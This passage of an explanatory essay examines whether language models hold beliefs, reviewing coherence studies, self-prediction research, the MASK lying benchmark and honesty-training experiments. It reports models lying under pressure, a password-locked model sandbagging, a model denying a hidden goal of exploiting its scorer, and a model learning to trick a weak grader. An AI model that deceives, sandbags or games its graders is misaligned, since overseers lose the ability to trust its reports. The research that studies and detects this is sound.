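Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on four-fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest, about 100 per area. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in those models' responses.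 The less capable models did much worse.

A single hidden number for each case seems to be enough. Smolin and Wilder tried using two, and separately tried more flexible curves, but neither made the predictions noticeably better. They also fitted the curves to two framings and predicted the third, and did the same with areas. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models, which should not have happened if those models had learned one habit for bets and another for thresholds.

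In the best models, the probability stated in response to one prompt recovered over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of the other responses together. For example, if the other responses gave a concordance of 0.90, where guessing gives 0.50, that one report would give at least 0.86. This is useful to anyone who wants to measure a belief without many prompts, which benchmarks of lying such as MASK assume is possible.

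Weaker models showed framing effects, often needing a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing. Suppose such a model screens patients above 10% but accepts the matching bet only above 25%. If it believes the 70-year-old has a 15% chance of being ill, it will screen him but decline the bet. One belief with two thresholds explains both responses, even though they seem contradictory. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion might even make the responses reasonable. They suggest that weaker models can also have degrees of belief, without holding them directly as probabilities.

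Explaining framing effects this way makes the main test rather lenient, because the fitted values of α can absorb a model's mistakes about what its instructions mean. The test on unseen framings is stricter. Consistency could also have a more ordinary source, the reasoning that the prompts told the model to write out before responding. A strong model could estimate the risk in words each time and compare the estimate with the threshold. It would then behave as if it had one belief about the patient, but it might have formed that belief afresh in every conversation.

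### Five runs of reasoning about one case

Smolin and Wilder tested how much a model's belief depends on the conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason in words about each case five separate times, without asking for a number. They then continued separately from the end of each passage five times, asking for a probability each time. With 30 cases in each area, this gave 750 probabilities per model and area.

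Typically, about half of the variation in the answers about a case came from which passage they followed. For example, one passage about the 70-year-old might emphasize his age and lead to answers around 25%, while another might emphasize his lack of diabetes and lead to answers around 10%. But because "half" is only a share of the variation, whatever its size, it would also fit a model whose answers all lay between 14% and 16%.

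In a second, more informative experiment, Smolin and Wilder generated 20 passages for each case and asked all 16 prompts after each passage. They then predicted some of the responses from other responses, given either after the same passage or after a different passage about the same case. Responses after a different passage were still fairly good predictors, so conversations with the same model about the same patient tend to lead to similar beliefs. Responses after the same passage were generally better predictors, and sometimes much better. Part of the belief therefore comes from the weights and the facts of the case, and part is specific to the instance. Neither model was among the strongest tested, so the instance's share might differ in those.

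A random step in the reasoning isn't new evidence about the patient, so an ideal reasoner's belief wouldn't depend on it. But people who think about a hard case twice can also reach different estimates. Answers to the sugar question probably vary less between runs, because the model can recall the experts' verdict and has less to work out. A developer who wants the answer that the weights favour can average over many runs.

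Other work also finds that models are more coherent within a conversation than across conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether stated probabilities obey basic rules, such as adding up to 1 and staying the same when an event is described differently. Probabilities from separate conversations often broke these rules, but stronger models mostly obeyed them within a single conversation. Some of this coherence may arise because the model can read its earlier answers. *From Drift to Coherence* found that when models answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, their probabilities drifted at first. If a model's beliefs were coherent, repeating an answer without new evidence would not predictably make it more confident.

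*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* tested models on a version of twenty questions and found that, even within one conversation, the target a model had implicitly chosen shifted from turn to turn.

### Bets against one's own forecast

Several studies have found that models act against the beliefs they state. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, took questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and asked seven models how confident they were about each. They then showed the models the market's probability and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. A model that gives an event 80% when the market gives it 60% should bet that it will happen. No model bet on the side favoured by its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the opposite side more than half the time. In a practice round with a fair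 coin, GPT-4o and both Gemini 2.5 models placed perfect bets, so they understood the task.

The betting prompt contained the market's probability and the confidence prompt didn't, so the models could reasonably have revised their estimates before betting. But this would justify only making small bets. If a model's estimate is 80% and the market's is 60%, moving part of the way towards the market still leaves the estimate above 60%, so the model should still bet on the event.

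The bets were consistent, though. Pal and colleagues gave the models two different goals, one of which called for more caution, and the side a model chose under one goal correlated at around 90% with the side it chose under the other. So something fairly stable guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence the models had reported. A simulator theorist could say that the first prompt produced a forecaster and the second a trader, each with its own opinions. Pal and colleagues offer two more ordinary explanations and think both are probably partly right. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the quantity a model acts on, or the model may have no fixed confidence at all.

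The same models were moderately consistent in two other experiments. In one, they could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure, and in the other, they were told that their answer was wrong. Most models searched more when their confidence was low and deferred less to the challenge when it was high, but there were many exceptions. Open models behaved more consistently afterwards when they were asked to state their confidence along with their first answer.

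*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models that faced penalties for wrong answers kept answering when they should have abstained, and a simple rule based on their stated confidence would have done better. Stated confidence may reflect how committed a model is to its answer more than how likely the answer is to be right, as Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*.

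It is unclear exactly why Smolin and Wilder found so much more coherence than Pal and colleagues. Smolin and Wilder's best models are newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, and coherence rose with capability in their tests. In Pal and colleagues' experiments, models that were better at a task also tended to be more consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models. The tasks also differed. Smolin and Wilder put the evidence about a patient in every prompt and mostly scored whether their predictions ranked the responses correctly. Pal and colleagues asked about future events and counted every bet on the wrong side of a price.

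### Knowing more than one says

A more exact test checks whether the stated probability contains everything the model uses to decide. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models for a probability of disease in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, then diagnoses 40 of them as ill and 60 as healthy. If 30% reflects everything the model can tell about them, the disease should be equally common in both groups, with 12 cases among the 40 and 18 among the 60. If there are instead 20 cases among the 40 and 10 among the 60, the diagnoses relied on information that the stated probability left out.

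Yamin and colleagues found such extra information in all 16 combinations of model and medical task, though the amount was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 6% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Smolin and Wilder applied a version of this test to the z they had inferred from all 16 responses and found that the extra information was below 5% on their measure for highly capable models.

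This kind of failure should matter to the report's main question, because a model that stated the rater's opinion but acted on its own estimate would fail in the same way. The failure isn't evidence that models do this, however, because a model that rounds its probabilities would fail too.

A second condition is that decisions should move in the right direction as the stated probability rises. Results in 15 of the 16 combinations were consistent with this, although six of those were also consistent with no clear increase. The models did worse on a purely mathematical check, so stating probabilities that add up properly and acting on them are evidently different skills. A patient's overall probability of disease should equal the average of the probabilities for the groups he might belong to, weighted by how likely he is to belong to each. The models' stated probabilities typically departed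 from this rule by much more than those of a simple statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities.

Models are also inconsistent in how they revise beliefs. Suppose a model gives a disease a 10% probability and says that a test result is four times as likely in someone who has it. Bayes' rule then gives about 31%, so a model that directly answers 45% is inconsistent with its own figures. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, measured such departures for several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some ways produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, and others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. But the rule of thumb often led to better results on the task, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models' explicit estimates of the probabilities are wrong. Similarly, an experienced doctor's hunch can be more accurate than her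 arithmetic, and it may be the better guide to what she believes.

Models also seem to update their beliefs more coherently as they become more capable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* found this across five families of models that had only been pre-trained. These models had no trained Assistant, so this coherence can't come entirely from the Assistant's character. But it may not last. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games updated their beliefs in a roughly Bayesian way at first and less so as play went on. In early rounds, the beliefs read from the models' internal states followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated.

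None of this rules out belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either, but seem coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. By that standard, the best recent models probably have beliefs about questions like the ones on kidney disease. It is much less clear that GPT-4o had beliefs when it bet against its own forecasts.

### Questions without a recorded answer

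In all these cases, a fact could settle the matter. No fact could settle "Should schools ban sugary snacks?" in the same way, because two people who agree about the results of every trial can still disagree about a ban. One could still look for a hidden degree of support for a ban and test whether it predicts answers to differently worded questions. But no outcome would settle a bet on whether schools should ban the snacks, and new wording can raise a new consideration, such as parents' freedom to choose. An opinion that changes with the wording may therefore show that the model's reasons conflict, as people's often do.

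A model's answers can change sharply when the question invites moral judgement. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude for probabilities about men and women. The models' final estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their earlier estimates. In a related experiment, the models rated a person who had made Bayesian judgements, and Claude always gave that person the lowest score for fairness. One can consistently think that an inference is accurate and that it is unfair to make. But a developer who asked only about fairness would misjudge what the model considers likely.

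If an opinion did survive every rewording, the reason could be that a company trained its assistant to give the same balanced reply whenever school snacks come up. For matters of fact, *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) suggests the better check of asking about related facts and treating consistent answers to all of them as the sign of a structured belief. For the snack ban, one would ask about fizzy drinks, packed lunches and cake sales, where a memorised reply would be less likely to fit.

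### What would expose a consistent simulator

Consistency has the same weakness here as in the search for truth probes, because the rater who blames sugar is consistent too. An assistant that had become an evaluation simulator would repeat the rater's opinion under all 16 prompts, so Smolin and Wilder's method would infer a high z for the sugar theory and find that this z predicted all the answers well. If the assistant never used its own estimate of what sugar does, it would also pass the tests of Yamin and colleagues. They prove that passing both of their main conditions shows only that some nearly rational agent who held the stated belief could have behaved the same way. They also note that a sophisticated enough agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

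A well-played character would pass for the same reason. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) treats consistent beliefs as part of what makes a language model a coherent character. Smolin and Wilder's results therefore count against a version of the simulator view on which every new framing brings in a new speaker, but a simulator theorist needn't hold that version. All 16 prompts call for the same kind of careful professional judgement, so one speaker could naturally answer them all.

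To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to vary the speaker and the listener while keeping the facts the same. They would also have to supply evidence that the evaluator would ignore. The table gives the degree of belief they should expect to infer in each case.

| What produces the answers | New framing | New audience | Another well-informed speaker | Evidence that the rater would ignore |
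|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief, honestly reported | Same | Same | Same | Changes |
| A prediction of what the present listener thinks | Same | Changes | Same | Stays the same if the rater is listening |
| A prediction of what one fixed rater thinks | Same | Same | Same | Stays the same |
| The belief of one character | Same | Same | May change | Changes if the character would accept it |

The third row is the most troublesome. A model that tailors its answers to please each user will change them when the user changes, but a model that learned its raters' opinions in training may repeat those opinions to everyone. The only way to detect this is to give the model evidence that the raters would ignore, or ask it questions that they are known to get wrong.

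Changing the audience while keeping the facts the same is harder than it sounds, because a listener's opinion can itself be evidence. *BASIL* (2025) offers a way to allow for this. It studies sycophancy by comparing the probability that a model states after reading new information with the one that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own earlier estimates. Suppose the model gives the sugar theory 5%, and a parent then says that she is certain of it. If parents would say this 70% of the time if the theory were true and 60% of the time if it were false, the model should move to

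(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.6) ≈ 0.06

If the model gives 40% instead, its own stated probabilities imply that about 34 points of the change are not a response to evidence. *BASIL* does not claim that stated probabilities correspond to anything inside the model, and it measures those probabilities rather than a range of decisions.

Smolin and Wilder vary the framing but not the audience or the speaker. The role-play experiments with Darwin and other characters vary the speaker, and check the model's behaviour with a challenge and a follow-up question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues vary what the model knows about its user and measure how much it agrees. These studies contain the parts of the fuller test but don't combine them.

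One way to do so would be to treat each speaker as another framing. A model that plays a layman should give a layman's answers, so those answers alone can't show that the network's estimate has changed. But researchers could fit a separate α and β for each speaker while keeping a single z for each case. A doctor's answers should depend heavily on z, which means a large β, and a layman's should hardly depend on it. Researchers could infer z from what the model says as the doctor, then use it to predict what the same model says as a statistician or as the Assistant. If that worked as well as prediction within one speaker, it would be hard to maintain that the network keeps a separate estimate for each speaker. If predicting across speakers required a second hidden number, the simulator theorist would have the better explanation.

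## Self-prediction and honesty training

A developer could also ask the Assistant about itself, such as whether it believes what it told the parent about sugar or was only agreeing with her. The network answers this question as it answers any other, by continuing the text, so it could reply with what an assistant in that position would probably say. Its self-report is better evidence than such a prediction only if it draws on information about this network that an outsider predicting the Assistant would lack.

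### Two models predict the same answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, tested self-prediction by asking models about their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. For example, they asked a model what the second letter of its response would be if it were asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". The model would have continued with "Togo", so the correct prediction is "o". They found the correct answers by giving the model the actual request in a separate conversation, and they didn't let it reason in writing before predicting.

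Untrained models did little better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues therefore trained Llama 3 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour, and tested both models on kinds of task left out of the training. They also repeated the experiment with the models swapped.

| Whose behaviour | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
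|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3 70B) |

Llama predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o also predicted its own behavior better than Llama did, so the gap can't be explained by one model being better at prediction overall. Training GPT-4o on more data didn't close the gap, because its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The advantage in self-prediction was only 0.8 points for GPT-3.5, a weaker model.

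The trained models could also predict, to some extent, how likely their different answers were. Suppose a model continues a list of animals with "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter of its answer is then "a" 70% of the time, so a well-calibrated model asked to predict that letter should give "a" a probability of 70%. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so they gave no direct information about these percentages. Yet on such a task, Llama's average error fell from 23.0 to 8.7 after training to predict itself, compared with 21.3 after training for cross-prediction.

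In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed its answers to prompts outside that data. They had not trained it to predict its new answers, but its self-predictions matched them 35.4% of the time and matched the old ones 21.7% of the time.

### What an outsider lacks

If a network answers questions about the Assistant only from what it has learned about that character, as it does for the sugar rater, then GPT-4o should have predicted Llama's behaviour at least as well as Llama did. GPT-4o had the same record of that behaviour to learn from and was better at learning. But Llama predicted itself better, so it probably used something that wasn't in the record. This counts against the purest version of the simulator view, on which a self-report is a prediction from the outside.

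Binder and colleagues think that the extra information comes from self-simulation. Given "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first work out that it would write "Fuji" and then read off the second letter, "u", before producing any text. A simulator theorist can accept this account. The network that writes a character's lines is the best predictor of those lines, and it might have the same advantage in predicting a bard or a ghost, though Binder and colleagues didn't test this. On this reading, the network has special access to what a speaker would say, which may differ from what the network takes to be true. For example, a model that flatters parents could correctly predict that it would tell this parent that the cake was to blame.

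The models also couldn't predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They couldn't detect when someone's opinion had biased their answers either, which a developer worried about sycophancy would want a model to report.

### The dispute over introspection

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design. Llama may predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does only because GPT-4o is so unlike it. For a fairer comparison, Song and colleagues included nearly identical models, which differ only in the random numbers their training started from.

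They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences that differ slightly, one grammatical and the other not. A model's direct preference for the first sentence is

log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

where P is the probability that the network gives to the sentence as text. They then asked each model in words which sentence was better English, and measured how well its stated preferences matched its own probabilities and those of other models. If models introspect, the match should be better within one model than between near twins. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Similar models predicted each other well, and a model predicted itself about as well as one would expect from its being similar to itself.

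Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, so their result doesn't overturn Binder's. It does suggest that ordinary models don't use their own probabilities when asked about them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models, because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but denies that this demonstrates any explicit awareness of their own processing.

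Later experiments have mostly been evidence against a special advantage in self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Both are much smaller than Llama 3 70B, which may matter, since GPT-3.5 had only a small advantage. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage, and concluded that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting its own behaviour.

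In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how often they would show various behaviours. When they could read their own measured history, their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the results. Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same histories as an outsider, reached 0.28. The models did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information seems to have come from the record.

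In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that self-simulation would give a model privileged access, but they hold that introspection also requires second-order computation, meaning that the network represents something about its own representations. A thermostat that prints "I am too hot" above a certain temperature doesn't meet this requirement, even if its reports are accurate.

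They also re-examined an experiment more closely related to belief. A model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, the prompt presents evidence for Rome, and the model has to report how strongly it represents each answer internally. Llama 3 70B put the strength of the remembered answer in the correct group, out of three, 46% of the time. A simple probe given only the network's initial encodings of "France" and "Rome" was correct 50% of the time. The probe had no information about the conflict between the two answers, so a model could succeed without examining its beliefs.

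Much of this matters less to the parent than to the study of introspection. Singh and colleagues mention a philosophical account on which people answer "Do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true. A model could likewise answer "What do you yourself think?" by considering what sugar does, without inspecting anything inside itself. Failures of introspection are therefore not evidence that a model lacks an answer of its own. But they are a good reason to doubt a model's explanation of *why* it answered as it did, because considering sugar won't reveal whether the model was trying to please the parent.

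### A neutral question as the measure of belief

To train or test a model's honesty, researchers have to distinguish lies from mistakes, which requires some measure of what the model believes. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a model's belief as the answer it gives when it is not pressured to lie, provided that it answers related questions consistently.

Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a fact that one can check. The researchers give the model a prompt that makes a false statement useful, for instance by having it write publicity for an organisation that the truth would embarrass. In separate conversations, they ask about the same fact neutrally three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Otherwise they compare its belief B with its statement under pressure,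 S, and with the truth, T:

- The model lies if S ≠ B.
- It is inaccurate if B ≠ T.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples in which the model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, using a prompt meant to take it out of its role. Its answers matched the researchers' labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. They note that the model may sometimes have stayed in the role.

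Under this method, the beliefs of whichever speaker answers the neutral question count as the model's own. Someone who thinks the Assistant is the model will accept that assumption. A simulator theorist can say that the benchmark compares two characters, an assistant and a publicist, who may both be sincere. Ren and colleagues guard against one version of this problem by excluding obvious fiction and prompts with new evidence that might change what the model believes. GPT-4o's admissions suggest that the Assistant could recognise the publicist's claims as false, but it could do so by comparing them with its own answer, as it would with anyone's claims.

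MASK can show that a model changes its answer under pressure, but not where the answer it gives without pressure came from. If an Assistant said "yes" to the sugar theory both with and without pressure, MASK would count it as honest but inaccurate, whether it sincerely believed the theory or was predicting its raters' opinion.

### Training models to admit things

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared many ways of making dishonest models honest. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used five settings:

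- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gets a role from MASK that presses it to say something false.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user hints at a harmful purpose, though it answers correctly otherwise.
- A specially trained model solves maths problems well only if the prompt contains a password.
- Another model follows instructions written in a cipher and denies knowing about them.
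- A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 has a hidden goal, to exploit the biases of the system that scores its answers, and denies having one.

Wang and colleagues used no labels or sample answers from these settings, because developers most need an honest model where they can't check its answers. They trained the models on unrelated conversations in which a prompt encourages deception and the model answers honestly anyway. In one, a car-advice assistant instructed to play down serious faults tells a driver with grinding brakes that he can drive to work. When asked whether that was honest, it admits the advice was dishonest and potentially dangerous.

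This training raised the average rate of honest answers across the five settings from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Any further training might have made the models lose the ability to lie, so Wang and colleagues also trained them on computer code, ordinary instructions and web text. None of these had nearly as much effect. The best method reached about 80% or more in three settings, but the model with the hidden goal still mostly denied having one.

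They also asked the models to judge transcripts of their own statements. The dishonest models scored 0.82 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the best honesty training and prompting raised this only to 0.88. So a model that had learned to lie in one kind of conversation often identified the same lie in another.

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method they call confessions. After giving its ordinary answer, the model writes a separate report that lists what the user and the instructions required, whether the answer complied, and what the model was unsure about. A second model rewards the report for accuracy. The reward for the first answer is separate, so admitting a fault shouldn't reduce it. The researchers mixed this training into OpenAI's usual reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results.

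The researchers tested the reports on tasks designed to produce specific faults, such as deliberately answering badly. GPT-5-Thinking admitted such faults quite often without the extra training, and somewhat more often with it. They found no intentional omissions in its incorrect reports before or after the training; the errors came from confusion or ambiguity.

In one task, the model had to write texts with a fixed number of words in each line. It learned to trick a weak grader into passing texts with the wrong number. The grader caught about half of the faulty texts at the start and fewer as training went on, but the share that the model admitted to in its confessions rose to 100%.

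### Uncovering an answer or installing a narrator

These results have two possible explanations. The network may have already contained the honest answer, and the training removed whatever kept the Assistant from giving it. That would support the idea that the model has an answer of its own. Or the training may have created a new, candid speaker, whose reports the network predicts as it predicts everyone else's. In that case, developers would have found a more useful character to question.

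Some of the models' admissions contained information that a model could not have made up just by sounding candid. After honesty training, the model with the cipher correctly reported that a coded instruction told it to "treat each moment like high drama". The password model also became better at maths without the password. The honesty data taught neither the cipher nor the maths, so the information must have been in the network beforehand. This supports the view that honesty training uncovers existing information, at least as an account of where the content comes from.

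Getting the network to reveal concealed content does not make that content the Assistant's. Wang and colleagues also got honest answers by asking the network to write as an author who normally writes the Assistant's lines and is now explaining how he does it. This prompt worked surprisingly well. The author is a different speaker from the Assistant, yet he could report what the Assistant concealed. That is hard to explain if the concealed fact was one character's private belief, and easier if several speakers can draw on the same network's information. The information may therefore come out through a candid narrator, created by training or a prompt.

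A narrator can report errors that aren't there. In one check on the password model, Wang and colleagues had the network write the user's next message after a maths solution. The imagined user called the solution wrong in 77% of the cases where it was wrong, but also in 40% of the cases where it was right. The network clearly had some information about which solutions were faulty, but many of the complaints seem to reflect a general tendency to find fault.

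Wang and colleagues also tried to create a separate narrator. They trained the model to be honest whenever a special tag appeared, and in some versions they also trained the Assistant to lie when the tag was absent. They hoped that the tagged speaker would share the Assistant's knowledge without its dishonesty. But the model sometimes told the same lies with the tag, and the honesty training also made the Assistant more honest without it. These results fit better with a change to the Assistant's own character than with the neat addition of a second speaker. That change could be described as installing a more candid Assistant or as removing its habit of lying.

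Samuel Marks, who worked on the Anthropic comparison and co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, draws one lesson from this work about honesty training: it helps only if it includes cases where the model would otherwise have lied. The evidence comes from self-report fine-tuning, in which a model gives a wrong answer half the time and then truthfully reports whether it did. If the training leaves out the wrong answers, the model already reports honestly, and the training has almost no effect elsewhere.

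The persona selection model also predicts that showing a language model a candid narrator isn't enough, so this lesson doesn't favour uncovering over that model. Suppose the network gives a weight of 0.7 to a candid Assistant and 0.3 to a liar, and both would say that Paris is in France. By Bayes' rule, an example in which the Assistant says so leaves both weights unchanged. Only examples where the two would answer differently provide evidence about which of them is speaking.

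Marks also concludes that nobody has clearly succeeded in creating a separate channel for honest reports, though he expects it to be possible. He doubts that OpenAI's confessions are an exception, because the model didn't seem to be hiding anything before this training. He guesses that the training made its reports more thorough. He also suspected that the model was learning to suit the grader, but withdrew this after Gabriel Wu, who worked on the confessions, explained that the tests used a different judge with different instructions. Wu acknowledges that on some tests the trained model also confessed slightly more often to faults it hadn't committed.

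Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, is cautiously optimistic that the separate channel works. Wu points to the task with the miscounted words, where the model learned to trick the grader though nobody intended to teach it deception. He adds that trying harder to find the correct answer is, for most purposes, close to being more honest. The disagreement is largely about what would have happened in an experiment that OpenAI hadn't run, the same task without confession training. Barak expects that the rate of confession would have stayed flat. Marks thinks it might have risen anyway, because he hasn't seen models become more secretive as they learn such tricks.

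### Confessing to someone else's mistake

Self-report fine-tuning offers another way to compare the two explanations. The original method usually trains the model to confess to a wrong answer it would never have given. In a 2026 forum post, Chaurasia, Tan and Li compared this with training the model to confess to its own mistakes, using GPT-4.1 and the same questions in both cases.

Training on foreign mistakes had much broader effects. In one test, a prompt told the model to argue for an answer and conceal any error. After training on foreign mistakes, the model confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than to correct ones. The gap was only 5 points after training on its own mistakes, no better than the original model's. The model trained on foreign mistakes was also far more likely to reveal a hidden objective while acting as a tutor.

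But it also became much less reliable. On factual questions that the original model could answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 11% for the version trained on its own mistakes. The size of the effect is uncertain because the post lists the original model's error rate as essentially zero in its summary but 9% in its results, and it covers one model and mostly one random seed. Still, the 37-point gap between the two versions is hard to dismiss, and the original recipe for this training produced a similar error rate of 43%.

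A model that keeps giving false answers and then reports that they were false looks much like a newly installed character. If the training had only removed an obstacle to honesty, we would not expect the first answers to get worse. But to recognise which answers are false, this character has to rely on an estimate of the facts that the network had already learned.

Chaurasia and colleagues tested whether the version trained on the model's own mistakes learned less about honesty because the model sincerely believed them. They compared mistakes that the model gave rarely with mistakes that it gave most of the time, and found that the difference had little effect on how far the training carried over. They have no confirmed explanation for why mistakes that aren't the model's own work better, and nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4.1's activations to look for one.

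### Asking about the cake afterwards

Suppose the Assistant tells a parent that the cake made her son hyperactive, while the network gives this a probability of 0.05. A developer then trains the Assistant to be honest about other topics, such as car brakes and hidden instructions, and asks whether it told the parent what it thinks. If the training uncovers an existing answer, the Assistant should say that trials have found no such effect and that it was agreeing with her. But it could say the same thing if the training only taught the network to predict what a candid narrator would say, so one such confession wouldn't show which had happened.

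The developer should also ask about conversations in which the Assistant correctly told a parent that sugar has no effect. A narrator who has learned that confession is what follows such questions will apologise for these too. Suppose that it confesses to 77% of false answers and 40% of correct ones, like the imagined user in the maths test. If one in ten of its answers to parents is false, the share of confessions that are deserved is

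(0.1 × 0.77) / (0.1 × 0.77 + 0.9 × 0.40) ≈ 0.18

Such a confession to a parent would usually be an apology for a correct answer. The developer should have more confidence in a model that confesses to its false answers and stands by its correct ones, whether it writes as the Assistant, a paediatrician or an author. That would be good evidence that the reports of all three characters depend on the same estimate of what sugar does.

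If the grader of the confessions shares the rater's belief about sugar, it will reward the Assistant for apologising for a correct answer, so the theorem on mistaken evaluators applies to confessions too. Giving confessions a separate reward removes the incentive to hide a known fault, but it doesn't correct the grader's mistaken beliefs.
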